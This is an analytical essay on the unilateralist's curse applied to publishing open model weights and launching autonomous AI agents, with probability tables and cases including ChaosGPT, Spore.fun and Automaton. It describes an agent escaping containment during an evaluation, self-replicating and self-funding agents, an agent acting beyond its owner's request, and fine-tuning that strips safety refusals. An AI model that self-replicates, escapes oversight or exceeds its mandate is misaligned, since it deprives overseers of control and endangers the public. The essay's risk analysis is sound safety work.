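# The unilateralist's curse and the release of autonomous AI agents

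## What the unilateralist's curse is and what counts as releasing an autonomous agent

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for a harmful action to happen too often when any one of several well-meaning people can take it alone. Each of them may misjudge whether the action would do more good than harm, and it goes ahead if even one of them favours it. The outcome therefore depends on the most optimistic estimate, which is usually too high. With AI, the action is the release of an autonomous agent, a system that pursues a goal by using computers without a person approving each step.

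Three researchers at Oxford named the problem. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) was a working paper for the university's Future of Humanity Institute. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) is the finished version, with the same model and more examples. They took the structure from what economists call the winner's curse in auctions. Bidders who want the same object each guess its worth and the highest guess wins, so if the average guess is about right, the winner pays too much. The unilateralist goes wrong by the same mechanism, but while trying to do what is best for everybody rather than to get a bargain.

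The curse doesn't require anyone to be selfish or biased. In the model, each person is as likely to be too gloomy as too hopeful, and only the group as a whole leans towards action. Bostrom and colleagues describe this as the reverse side of Condorcet's jury theorem, the eighteenth-century result that the average of many independent judgements gets closer to the truth as the group grows. In these cases, however, the outcome depends on the highest estimate of the action's value, which drifts further from the truth as the group grows.

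### Rabbits and gene drives

In the mid-1800s Australia had almost no wild rabbits, though many settlers could have introduced them. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, introduced some in 1859. He reportedly said that a few rabbits "could do little harm" and would offer a touch of home and some hunting. The rabbits' descendants stripped large areas of farmland.

Genetic evidence has since supported the story. Alves, Carneiro and colleagues (2022), in *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia*, sequenced genes from 62 mainland Australian rabbits and found that 57 of them, from sites thousands of kilometres apart, belonged to one group. They traced that group to the 24 animals that reached Melbourne for Austin on Christmas Day 1859. But rabbits had been arriving since 1788, when five domestic ones came with the First Fleet, and for seventy years the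 earlier introductions either died out or stayed local. Austin's consignment included wild-caught animals, and Alves and colleagues argue that this wild ancestry explains why his rabbits spread when earlier ones had not.

One release was enough to cause the damage, but most came to nothing. From that record, a settler in 1858 would have had decent grounds to expect the next batch to be harmless too. Austin's mistake looks like a reasonable estimate that was very far off, which is the kind of error the model describes. His motive fits the model less well, since he also wanted animals to hunt.

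The second example, gene drives, is closer to AI. A gene drive is a genetic alteration that nearly all of an organism's offspring inherit, instead of the usual half, so it can spread through a wild population. Someone might use one to stop mosquitoes from carrying malaria, but it might also reduce genetic diversity or be used for sabotage. Scientists disagree about how promising and how dangerous gene drives are. Bostrom and colleagues, who added this case for the 2016 version, point out that a person can act alone either by releasing the altered organism or by releasing the instructions for making it. Publishing the instructions affects wild populations only by enabling other people to make and release the organism.

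In both cases the people involved are in what the paper calls a unilateralist situation, in which each member of a group can carry out an action, or block it, whatever the others think. The curse requires several decision-makers who can each act alone. They must all be judging the same action by its effect on everyone, so that its value does not depend on who takes it, and each must be liable to error. Blocking covers vetoes, where the most pessimistic member decides, but releasing an AI agent is a case of carrying out an action. The curse can also apply to reversible actions. It is milder when people can undo the action, but undoing it still takes resources, and the damage may come before anyone notices.

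Bostrom and colleagues call these decision-makers "agents". That word has another meaning in AI, so it is clearer to use "actor" for the person, company or state that decides and "agent" for the AI system.

### Weights, agent software and autonomy

The AI models behind chatbots are networks of simple processing units, and the strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. Training adjusts these weights over an enormous quantity of examples until the model's output improves, so the weights contain what the model has learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts published in February 2026, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The resulting weights are stored in a file that can be copied for almost nothing.

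A model is closed if its developer keeps the file of weights to itself. Customers send requests to the company's servers through an app or a programming interface, and the company can watch what they do, refuse some requests, or cut them off. If the developer lets anyone download the file, the model is open-weight, and people can run it on their own machines. Many call such models "open source", usually wrongly. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that the term traditionally means the code and data are available too, and without those an outsider cannot rebuild the model. The distinction matters less here, because the weights alone are enough to run a model and alter it. Licence terms do little to limit what people do with the weights. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but *Beyond the Binary* reports allegations that they were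 used for Chinese military purposes.

The usual way to alter a model is fine-tuning, a further and much cheaper round of training on a smaller set of examples. A law firm might fine-tune a model on legal drafting, or a language community on texts in its own language. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a person who holds the weights can use fine-tuning to remove those refusals. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training through small changes that looked harmless, and standard tests often missed the damage.

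A developer also cannot take back an open model. A hosting site can delete its page, which stops casual users, but it cannot delete the copies on other people's disks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which came out of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and officials in May 2026, puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability. This means people can now run, without supervision, models roughly as capable as those the leading companies offered under supervision last year.

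A model by itself takes in text, produces text, and stops. Agent software lets it act. The software gives the model a goal and a description of the available tools, and the model's output names an action, such as a web search or a command to run. The software carries out the action, gives the model the result, and repeats the process. Hugging Face, which runs the main site for sharing open models, defines two parts of this software in *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*. The scaffold is the instructions and tool descriptions, and the harness is the loop that calls the model and determines when to stop. Other writers use either word for all of the agent software.

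Agent software is easy to get. OpenClaw, which first appeared in November 2025, is free, runs on the user's own hardware, keeps a memory between sessions and works with any major language model, according to TechRadar's *What is OpenClaw?*. Programmers have adopted few other tools as quickly. United Nations University's *the lobster in the machine* reports that one user's agent negotiated $4,200 off the price of a car by email while its owner slept, and that another, without being asked, filed a legal rebuttal to an insurer that had turned down its owner's claim. These are anecdotes, but they give a fair idea of what agents can do for individual users without step-by-step approval.

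An agent's autonomy is separate from how capable it is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without the user's involvement, and treats it as the developer's choice. The paper illustrates this with one example agent and one request, a question about the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, varying just the user's role across five levels. At the highest level, the user only observes while the agent plans and carries out long tasks and makes every decision. Anyone who controls the agent's software can make the same choice by removing the points where the agent stops to ask permission.

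*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such scales, says that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, but this is true only if "fully autonomous" means performing all tasks with no oversight or control. Less autonomy is enough to raise the question of release. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio locates the danger in AI that can act in the world without humans in the loop to check that its actions are acceptable. People already run agents at home that fit this description, since they plan, use tools and keep going with nobody approving each step.

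### Publishing weights and launching an agent

"Releasing" an autonomous agent can mean either of two acts, which are often confused. Publication means that a developer makes weights downloadable. Launch means that someone sets an autonomous agent running with no intention, or no means, of controlling it afterwards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses terms that do not quite match either. Its "model release" includes access through a company's programming interface, which leaves the company in control, and its "deployment" means making a finished system available for its intended use. The owner of the car-buying agent deployed it, in a small way, but did not launch it, because he could still switch it off.

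Publishing model weights puts developers in a unilateralist situation. As Özcan and colleagues observe, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to open. Each company decides about its own model, but a single release can make a given level of capability available to everybody, so the boldest developer's decision determines whether that happens. Developers can disagree in good faith, because open weights help criminals as well as poorer institutions that want to study and adapt models they could never afford to train, and no agreed method exists for weighing the benefits against the harms. The group of potential publishers is fairly small because training is so expensive, though a thief or a disgruntled employee with access to a closed model's weights would join it. As of December 2025, there was no confirmed public case of such a theft.

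Launching an agent is a unilateralist situation among everyone who has capable enough weights, agent software and a machine to run them on. Some of these people might sincerely think that an unsupervised agent would do more good than harm, and any of them could launch one without anyone's agreement. A person can also launch an agent on a closed model, but then the provider can notice and withdraw the service, while downloaded weights have no provider who could do this. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes more generally that users can copy, modify, host and redistribute a downloaded model beyond its developer's sight or influence.

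The first situation contributes to the second, much as with gene drives, because publishing the weights enlarges the group that can launch an agent. The AI case is arguably worse in one respect, since someone with instructions for a gene drive still needs a laboratory, while the weights are the finished product of the expensive stage. To judge publication well, a developer therefore has to estimate what the model can do and guess what its most optimistic downloaders will do with it.

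An agent that escapes during a test belongs under neither heading. On July 16, 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that it had detected and contained an autonomous agent inside its own systems. OpenAI's models were responsible, and OpenAI had been running them in a cybersecurity evaluation. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, counts the episode among its documented indications of loss of control. The writer Cal Newport, in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, calls it "spectacularly negligent" to equip such a system with hacking tools and let it run for days unmonitored. Fair or not, that is a charge of poor containment. Nobody at OpenAI had to decide that an intrusion into Hugging Face would be good for the world. More laboratories running more tests will mean more accidents, but that would be so even if every laboratory judged the value of every test correctly,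 and the curse is about misjudged value. (One could construct a unilateralist situation around the decision to run a risky test. The action under judgement would then be the test.)

### What the application assumes

Extending the argument from rabbits to AI agents requires five assumptions, and each must be made separately for publication and for launch.

1. Many actors can do it. If only one developer has a model worth worrying about, or only one person has the means to launch, there is still a risk of error, but no group in which the highest estimate wins.
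2. They judge a common value. Each asks whether the act would be good for everyone, and would refrain if the answer were no. A company that publishes to win customers, or a person who launches out of spite, may do the same damage for a different reason.
3. Their errors differ. Developers who read the same test results and share the same blind spot will all publish or all hold back, and adding another of them changes little.
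4. One act suffices. The first publication or launch brings about most of the harm, and nobody else's restraint makes up for it. The rabbits that arrived before Austin's are the picture of how this can fail.
5. The act is in truth harmful on balance. The same arithmetic that makes a bad action too likely makes a good one nearly certain, and where the action is good, a single bold actor among timid ones does everybody a favour.

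## How the chance of a bad release grows with the number who can act

If all five assumptions hold, Bostrom and colleagues' model gives the chance that somebody goes ahead with a harmful act, and the derivation takes only a few lines.

### The formula

The true value of the act, V*, is positive if the act would do more good than harm and negative if it would do more harm. Nobody knows V*, but each actor has an estimate equal to V* plus a random error. The errors are independent and average zero. F(x) is the probability that an error is at most x. The actors are naive, meaning that each acts whenever their own estimate is above zero and infers nothing from the others' restraint.

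If the act is harmful, an actor goes ahead only when the error is large enough to push the estimate above zero. With V* at −1, that takes an error of more than +1. In general the error has to exceed −V*, and the probability of this is

p = 1 − F(−V*).

Nothing happens if every actor correctly judges the act to be harmful. One actor does so with probability 1 − p. Because the errors are independent, all N actors do so with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

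P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Calculating the chance of a bad release requires an assumption about how the errors are distributed. Bostrom and colleagues use a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of errors fall between −1 and +1. V* is measured in the same unit, so an act worth −1 is harmful by about as much as people commonly misjudge the value of such acts.

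| Actors able to release (V* = −1) | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% |
| 4 | 49.9% |
| 5 | 57.8% |
| 10 | 82.2% |
| 20 | 96.8% |

A single actor gets this case wrong about one time in six, a respectable rate for a hard question. With five equally accurate actors, a bad release is more likely than not. These group sizes roughly fit publication, since few developers can train a leading model.

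Launching an agent takes far less, so the number of possible actors is much larger. But perhaps a launch would be so obviously bad that hardly anyone would misjudge it. If V* is −3, only one actor in 741 mistakes the act for a good one.

| Actors able to release (V* = −3) | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.135% |
| 100 | 12.6% |
| 1,000 | 74% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% |

Even a plainly bad launch becomes likely once thousands of people can make it. Larger groups of naive actors are also likely to make worse mistakes. The expected loss from an act is its harm multiplied by the chance that someone does it. With five actors, this loss peaks at about 0.6, for acts whose true value is near −1, because the group rarely does anything much worse. With 1,000 actors, it peaks at about 2.6, for acts worth about −2.7.

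Better judgement can help a small group avoid a bad release, but it probably can't make up for a very large number of actors. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay on campaigning for the welfare of AI systems, considers ten organisations that each misjudge a tricky decision 10% of the time. The chance that all ten get it right is only about 35%. If internal and external critics challenge their plans and the error rate drops to 3%, that chance rises to about 74%. For 10,000 actors to have a 50% chance of avoiding the mistake, each would have to err less than once in 14,000 decisions, and it is hard to think of any group that judges novel technologies that well.

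Requiring a second person helps less than one might expect. The same essay describes a variant in which no actor can start the thing alone but any two can, as when a launch needs one person with the software and another with the computers. With V* at −1, the risk among five actors drops from 57.8% to 18.1%. Among twenty it only drops from 96.8% to 84.9%, because a group that size usually contains several people who are wrong in the same direction. (This assumes that they can find each other.)

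The chance of a bad release depends heavily on how widely the actors' estimates vary. If the standard deviation of their errors doubles, the chance that at least one of twenty actors takes the act worth −3 rises from 2.7% to 75%. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) points out that there is little data on small chances of extreme harm, so people fall back on their preferred theories and arrive at very different answers. People disagree about autonomous agents for at least this reason, though nobody has measured the spread of their estimates in these units.

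The second table also relies on the extreme tail of the bell curve, where we have the least reason to trust it. Bostrom and colleagues prove that the risk approaches certainty as the group grows, unless errors have an upper limit and the act's harm exceeds it. In that case nobody can mistake the act for a good one, and the risk stays at zero for any number of actors. Large errors may also be more common than the bell curve allows. Under a Laplace distribution with the same standard deviation but fatter tails, the risk for 100 actors at V* = −3 is 51% instead of 12.6%. I would therefore not read the tables as forecasts for AI, but the risk still grows with N under any error distribution without that upper limit.

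N should also count only people whom nobody would stop. Armstrong's example is cooling the planet by spraying sulphates into the upper atmosphere. If most large cities could afford to do it, the formula implies that one of them almost certainly would. Armstrong doubts this, because negotiation and international agreements usually prevent such actions. That protection is weakest for new and under-regulated technologies with a small chance of extreme harm, and Armstrong places future AI in all of those categories.

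The actors in both tables are unselfish and have no bias towards action. Adding people who accept or want harm would raise the risk, as would ordinary optimism. If everyone overrates the act by one unit, the risk for 100 actors at V* = −3 rises from 12.6% to 90%. Shared caution lowers the risk, but a larger number of actors raises it again. If everyone underrates the act by one unit, the risk for 10,000 actors falls to 27%, but for 100,000 it is 96%.

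### Auctions and juries

Oil companies ran into the auction version of this problem in the 1950s and 1960s. Thaler and Imas (2025), in *Economics anomalies are interesting to read about, but do they matter?*, recount how engineers at Atlantic Richfield noticed that the company was usually disappointed by the sites where it had won the right to drill. Its own geologists had been unusually hopeful about these sites. More rivals made the problem worse, and Thaler (1988) quotes the engineers as saying that a bidder should feel "ill" after winning against 50 others.

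Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, tested this by auctioning coins and paper clips to 419 business students. Each lot was worth $8, but the students didn't know that. Their average estimate was $5.13, while the average winning bid was $10.01. The winners therefore lost about $2 on average, even though the students as a group had underestimated the value. Similarly, a group of actors who are cautious on average can still produce a bad release.

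Bazerman and Samuelson also told the students how many rivals they had, from 3 to 25. The more rivals a bidder has, the more strongly winning suggests that they overestimated the value, so a sensible bidder would bid less. The students' bids barely changed with the number. They were beginners playing for small sums and got no feedback between rounds, so this is weak evidence about a company with months to decide. It does suggest that people, like the naive actors in the model, don't make the correction spontaneously.

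Unlike an auction, which always has a winner, a release happens only if the highest estimate of its value is above zero. The risk therefore depends on how bad the release would be as well as on how many people could make it.

The model also quantifies the contrast with Condorcet's jury theorem. For the five actors in the first table, the chance that a majority wrongly favours the act is 3.1%, while the chance that at least one does is 57.8%. This gap widens as the group grows. With 100 actors, the average of their estimates typically misses the true value by about 0.1, while the highest estimate overshoots it by about 2.5. With 1,000, the average misses by about 0.03 and the highest overshoots by about 3.2, which is why an act worth −3 becomes likely at around that size. A larger group has more information between its members, but that information goes unused when any one of them can act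 alone.

### Shared errors

The risk depends on the number of separate estimates, which can be smaller than the number of actors. Suppose twenty actors form four groups of five, and everyone in a group relies on the same estimate, perhaps because they all trust the same safety test. The twenty then behave like four actors, and the risk at V* = −1 falls from 96.8% to 49.9%. Likewise, 10,000 potential launchers with only 100 distinct estimates between them carry the same risk as 100 actors, which is 12.6% at V* = −3.

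Would-be launchers are probably far from independent. They can read the same published test results and online arguments, and many of them probably ask the same few AI models whether to launch. Those models make similar mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 forecasting questions with known answers to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means exactly proportional. Human forecasters' errors usually have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. Asking another company's model for a second opinion therefore adds little information.

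It is unclear whether people absorb these errors. Spiro studied 179 questions that were open on the forecasting site Metaculus both before and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no more than would be expected if people were learning the truth. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an influence of the estimated size. Metaculus users are also much better forecasters than the models were, and someone deciding alone whether to launch an agent may rely on a model more than they did.

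A standard formula can help estimate how much partial overlap reduces the risk. It gives the number of independent forecasters that a correlated group is worth as N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between any two members' errors. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) apply it in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, where ten copies of one small model traded on the answers to factual questions. The copies' errors correlated at 0.70, so the ten were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and using 40 copies changed almost nothing. Errors from different model families correlated at 0.40, which makes ten models from different families worth about 2.2.

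This formula describes how well a group's average performs, so using its result in place of N can understate the risk of a bad release. Averaging cancels individual errors and leaves the shared part, whereas the highest estimate comes from whoever has the largest individual error on top of the shared one. The formula happens to give the right answer, four, for the four groups of five. For twenty actors whose errors correlate at 0.70, it gives 1.4, which implies a risk of 21% at V* = −1. The actual risk is about 51% if each error is the sum of a shared normal part and an individual normal part.

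The same calculation for the plainly bad launch, V* = −3, gives these figures:

| Actors | Independent errors | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.6% | 10% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 42% | 8% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 80% | 15% |

The curse is weaker but still substantial at the correlation usual among human forecasters. Most of it disappears at the correlation found among AI models, although the remaining 15% chance of a plainly bad launch is still worrying. Nobody has measured the correlation among would-be launchers. Even a figure for the typical pair would not show how large the risk is, because the person who matters is the outlier, who may be an outlier because they distrust what everybody else reads.

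*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether such correlations show models agreeing "too much" depends on what one counts as independent. Two models that both pass easy questions and fail hard ones will agree often, even if neither depends on the other. This is a fair objection to reading the correlation as evidence of common training, but it matters less for a release, where everyone faces the same question. If most of them misjudge it in the same direction, their errors are shared, whatever the cause.

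Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that a jury's independence and its competence are in tension. One plausible reason is that common evidence makes people better informed but also makes their judgments more alike. This similarity hurts a jury, because shared errors don't cancel out. In a unilateralist situation, good common evidence reduces the risk in two ways, by making each actor less likely to err and by making their remaining errors overlap. The danger is that the common evidence may be wrong. If all twenty actors rely on one flawed test, all of them, and not just one outlier, may be confident that the release is safe.

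### Repeated opportunities

So far each actor has decided only once, but an actor who declines to launch an agent today can reconsider next month, whereas one who launches it may be unable to take it back. If 100 actors each consider an act worth −3 on ten occasions, with an independent error each time, the chance that at least one of them acts is 74%, the same as for 1,000 actors deciding once. In practice, an actor's errors are rarely independent, because people tend to repeat their own mistakes. Still, a new argument or a change of mood can shift an estimate, and an actor who declined before will launch if the new estimate is above zero.

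A developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, so the number of people able to launch an agent with that model tends to grow.

The formula can overstate the risk over time if people learn from failures. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers might argue that an AI system is safe, considers the same formula for a collection of AI systems, any one of which might cause a disaster. It rejects the formula as naive, partly because developers would notice failed attempts. A developer who caught one system competently trying to copy its own weights out would watch all similar systems more closely, so the risk depends on whether an attempt succeeds before anyone catches one.

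This applies only partly to launches. A botched launch might frighten other people off or prompt governments to act. But the developer in *Safety Cases* controls all the systems in question, while nobody controls thousands of private computers running downloaded weights. People can also draw the wrong lesson from failures, as they did from the earlier rabbit introductions in Australia.

### When any one actor can block a good action

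The same reasoning applies in reverse when any one actor can veto a good action. An actor wrongly objects when a negative error pushes the estimate below zero, which has probability F(−V*). The chance that at least one of N actors does so is 1 − (1 − F(−V*))^N. If errors are symmetric around zero, the probabilities are the same as before. Five actors will block an action worth +1 in 57.8% of cases, and twenty will block it in 96.8%.

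Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. They acknowledge that some vetoes reflect national interest, which the model leaves out, but others may come from honest disagreement about what would be best for everyone.

Requiring every developer to agree before anyone publishes a model would prevent most bad releases, but it would also block many good ones. If a publication is worth −1, five developers who can each act alone go ahead 57.8% of the time, compared with about once in 10,000 cases under a unanimity rule. If it is worth +1, they miss it about once in 10,000 cases when each can act alone and 57.8% of the time under unanimity. A majority vote avoids both extremes in the mathematical model. Unanimity makes sense only where a wrong release would do much more harm than a wrong refusal, or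 where most proposed releases are bad.

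## Mistaken, reckless and malicious releasers

So far, every actor has wanted the common good and has gone wrong only by misjudging the act. But some people who could launch an autonomous agent are reckless or malicious. A reckless actor goes ahead despite expecting some net harm to others, perhaps for money, attention or curiosity, while a malicious actor goes ahead because of the harm. Both can launch a harmful agent without misjudging anything, so a measure that prevents honest mistakes may have no effect on them.

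### How much risk each type adds

If the launch is again worth −1 and errors follow the same bell curve, a naive actor, who launches when their estimate is above zero, does so 15.9% of the time. A reckless actor who accepts up to 2 units of expected harm to others launches whenever their estimate is above −2. This happens unless their error is below −1, so they launch 84.1% of the time. A malicious actor always launches.

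With one reckless actor, the chance of no launch is 15.9%. It takes about eleven naive actors to make the chance that low, since each holds back 84.1% of the time. If one of the five naive actors in the earlier example were reckless instead, the chance of a launch would rise from 57.8% to 92%.

The gap between the types widens as the launch gets worse:

| Chance that one actor launches | V* = −1 | V* = −3 | V* = −5 |
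|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 15.9% | 0.135% | 0.00003% |
| Reckless (accepts harm of up to 2) | 84.1% | 15.9% | 0.135% |
| Malicious | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At V* = −3, one reckless actor adds as much risk as about 128 naive ones. (The bottom row simplifies a little. A malicious actor could also err, and pass up a harmful launch in the belief that it would do good. At −1 this would happen 15.9% of the time, but at −3 only about once in 741.)

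For the worst launches, malice may matter more than error. Among 10,000 naive actors, the chance that at least one mistakes a launch worth −5 for a good one is about 0.3%. If one person in 10,000 is malicious, a group of that size has a 63% chance of containing at least one malicious person, however bad the launch is. But the 0.3% figure depends on the far tail of the bell curve used to model the naive actors' errors. With the fatter-tailed Laplace distribution, it rises to about 99%. Whether mistakes or malice are the greater concern therefore depends on how often sincere people are wildly wrong, which nobody has measured for autonomous agents.

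The three types also respond to different remedies. Evidence and argument only help with someone who would stop if convinced that the release was harmful. Suppose V* = −1 and better testing halves everyone's typical error. The naive actor then launches 2.3% of the time instead of 15.9%. The reckless actor launches 97.7% of the time instead of 84.1%, because better tests make it clearer that the harm is within the range they accept.

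A reckless actor may still respond to a penalty. If the threat of a fine or lawsuit cuts the harm they will accept from 2 to 1, their chance of launching falls to 50%, and they add as much risk as four naive actors instead of eleven. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, doubt that the law will deter everyone, because it requires an identifiable owner to hold responsible, and because people who launch an agent as an experiment or for ideological reasons may care little about legal risk if launching is cheap. Penalties probably work best on people who launch agents for profit.

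Only a lack of access will reliably stop malicious actors. Denying access would stop mistaken and reckless ones as well, but it would also block everyone with a good use for the same tools, so it matters how much of the risk comes from malice.

Developers who publish weights tend to be vague about whom they are guarding against. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes that they describe possible attackers by six attributes, including technical skill, money and the time they are willing to spend. All six concern what a person is able to do, which suits the paper's subject of weapons and cyberattacks but would leave out the intentions of someone launching an autonomous agent. A skilled, well-funded enthusiast who sincerely expects a free-running agent to benefit the world would get the same profile as a criminal with the same means.

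### How a race differs

People also do things they think harmful because they expect their rivals to do them anyway. Two developers might both believe, correctly, that the world would be better off if neither published its model. If both hold back, each gets 0. If only one publishes, it gets −1 and the other gets −3. If both publish, each gets −2. Each would rather hold back if it were sure the other would too, but will publish if it thinks the other is more likely than not to publish. Both can therefore end up at −2 even though neither misjudged the models.

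If every actor knew the act's true value, the curse would end but this race would continue. A promise that both developers could verify would end the race, but it would not affect a naive actor, who thinks the act is good whatever anyone else does. A rival's restraint is a sign in the curse that the act may be a bad idea, whereas in the race it removes the reason for acting.

A company may overrate its own model and also fear being left behind, so addressing only one of these might not stop it from publishing the model.

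### ChaosGPT and Truth Terminal

In April 2023 a little-known user set up ChaosGPT, a modified version of Auto-GPT, and told it to destroy humanity. Its other goals, according to Outlook Business, included global dominance, causing chaos and attaining immortality. Auto-GPT was early agent software that needed only a high-level goal from its user. The user switched on "continuous mode", which let the agent act without approval at each step. The user did this despite a warning, quoted by The Quint, that the program might "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorize".

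The agent searched Google for the most destructive weapon and settled on the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear bomb. It then planned to gain power by manipulating people by legal means, and started with Twitter, according to The Decoder. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* judged that the agent had neither the intelligence nor the means to operate dangerous weapons, so it could do no worse than tweet about them. The agent also depended on OpenAI's programming interface, according to Know Your Meme, so OpenAI could have cut it off.

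This launch looks more like a stunt or a warning than a serious plan to kill everyone, although the user's real intentions remain unclear. The agent had a public Twitter account, and a video of the run drew 119,000 views in a week. Someone with a serious plan would probably avoid that publicity. The launch was malicious if the agent's goal is taken literally, but the goal that someone types into an agent is poor evidence of what that person wants.

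Truth Terminal began as performance art. Hu, Liu and Rong (2025), in *Trustless Autonomy*, describe how the artist Andy Ayrey gave a chatbot its own Twitter account, where it obtained $50,000 in Bitcoin from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. A cryptocurrency token associated with the chatbot was briefly worth $1 billion in total. Ayrey then considered setting up a charitable trust, with a board to hold the agent's assets and guide its development. One would hope for this response from a well-meaning actor whose experiment outgrew its original scale. As Hu and colleagues point out, it depended on Ayrey's goodwill, and a less scrupulous creator might not have done the same.

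### Spore.fun

Spore.fun went further by making agents earn money to survive and reproduce. Marvin Tong and the team at Phala Network, a cloud-computing network that takes payment in cryptocurrency, opened it to the public on Christmas Day 2024. They called it a "Hunger Games for AI agents".

Each agent began by issuing a meme coin, a cryptocurrency token whose price depends almost entirely on attention. It promoted the coin on X and used the proceeds to rent its computing from Phala. If the coin's total value reached $500,000, the agent's software created a child with its own wallet and a slightly altered copy of the parent's settings. If the coin didn't reach that value within a set period, such as 14 days, the agent was supposed to shut itself down. The agents ran in sealed areas of computer chips that even the machines' owners could not inspect. Under the project's rules, only an AI could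 create another AI, but people could take part by trading the coins, talking to the agents or voting on proposals for their offspring.

In *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) followed the experiment from January to April 2025. They collected 17,214 posts by the original agent, traced the agents' transactions and interviewed two of the developers. The breeding worked as designed. The original agent produced two child agents, Adam and Eve, followed by generations of six, four and one. By May 18, 2025, only the original was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

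Spore.fun's developers had promised to stand back, but they kept intervening. Automated traders bought up new agents' coins as soon as they appeared, which left the agents short of money, so the developers twice changed how new coins were sold. They also had a kill switch that could end any agent, and X could suspend the agents' accounts. The agents were therefore less free of human control than the project's slogans suggested.

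It also showed how hard it is to estimate what a launch will do. Adam and Eve had identical code, but after two weeks of different conversations they posted opposite answers about whether people should have any say in their offspring. Strangers found they could get an agent to repeat an insult by sending it the same words many times. Anyone who judges a launch in advance has to guess what thousands of other people will do to the agent, so there is good reason to expect large errors.

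The makers' motives were probably mixed. They presented Spore.fun as an experiment in evolution, but Phala also sold the computing power the agents had to buy. People who traded the coins could lose money, and Hu and Rong question whether these traders had adequate warning. A maker who expected such losses and went ahead anyway was reckless on a small scale, unless they thought the experiment was worth the losses.

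### Automaton

On February 17, 2026, the developer Sigil Wen announced an AI that "earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human". The software, called Automaton, is free to download and modify. Conway Research's project page, *Automaton*, includes the phrase "No human operator required" in its definition of an automaton.

When someone installs the software, it creates a cryptocurrency wallet, gets access to paid services and begins carrying out that person's first instruction. It pays for its own computing. As its balance falls, it switches to a cheaper model and drops inessential tasks, and it stops when the balance reaches zero. An agent that earns enough can rent another server, fund a new wallet and start a child agent there. It can also rewrite most of its own code.

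Wen included safeguards. Every agent carries three laws that it cannot edit: never harm anyone, even to survive; earn money only through honest work; and never deceive. The software logs each change an agent makes to itself, and the agent's creator can audit the log. COAI Research's *Position* argues that these safeguards are inadequate because written rules don't guarantee behaviour, particularly in an agent that is about to run out of money, and an audit comes after the damage. *Position* concedes that current versions probably can't do serious harm.

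The agents also depended on suppliers that could cut them off. Wen's own cloud service provided the servers and access to models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, any of which could have withdrawn its models. But because the code is public, someone else could adapt it to run on downloaded weights, without depending on a model provider. In this respect, Wen's act was more like publishing instructions for a gene drive than releasing mosquitoes that carry one. Each person who installed the software then decided separately to set an agent running.

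Many seem to have done so. According to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), Wen said that thousands of automatons were running within days and that they used up server credits in minutes each time he added $1,000. He had reached the limit on his personal credit cards. He was vague about which agents were making money and how. About three months after its creation, the project had 4,524 stars (roughly, bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to SourcePulse's *automaton by Conway-Research*. Some critics thought the claims of evolution were overblown. *Web 4.0, perhaps the narrative most needed by cryptocurrency* (Cookie, 2026) mentions the complaint that the agents only updated their software packages and switched models.

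Wen's reasons sound partly like those of someone in a race. He argued that falling costs make autonomous agents inevitable, and that it would be safer to develop them in public than in private. But someone in a race would prefer that nobody acted, and Wen gave no sign of that preference. He was spending his own money to host more agents.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, soon objected in public. CryptoRank's *‘This is wrong,’ Vitalik Buterin slams Web4 vision of superintelligent AI* reports that he warned that this approach would make an "irreversible anti-human outcome" as likely as possible once AI was powerful enough, and that Wen would regret it. Buterin agreed that rapid progress would happen whatever any individual did, and concluded that people should try to choose its direction instead of speeding it up.

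Of these cases, this one is closest to the situation that Bostrom and colleagues describe. Two well-informed people judged the same act by its effect on the world and disagreed about whether it was good or bad. Buterin's words imply that Wen was mistaken, since a reckless or malicious person would have less to regret. But the code was already public, so the more pessimistic of the two could not prevent its release.

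A later project took more care before going live. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) asks whether a network of software agents, started by one person, can survive and grow without further human help. The agents rent servers and use them to distribute files. The researchers first ran the same code against replicas of the Bitcoin network and the server market. Such a trial should make them less likely to misjudge what the agents will do, but it doesn't address whether anyone should let the network spread.

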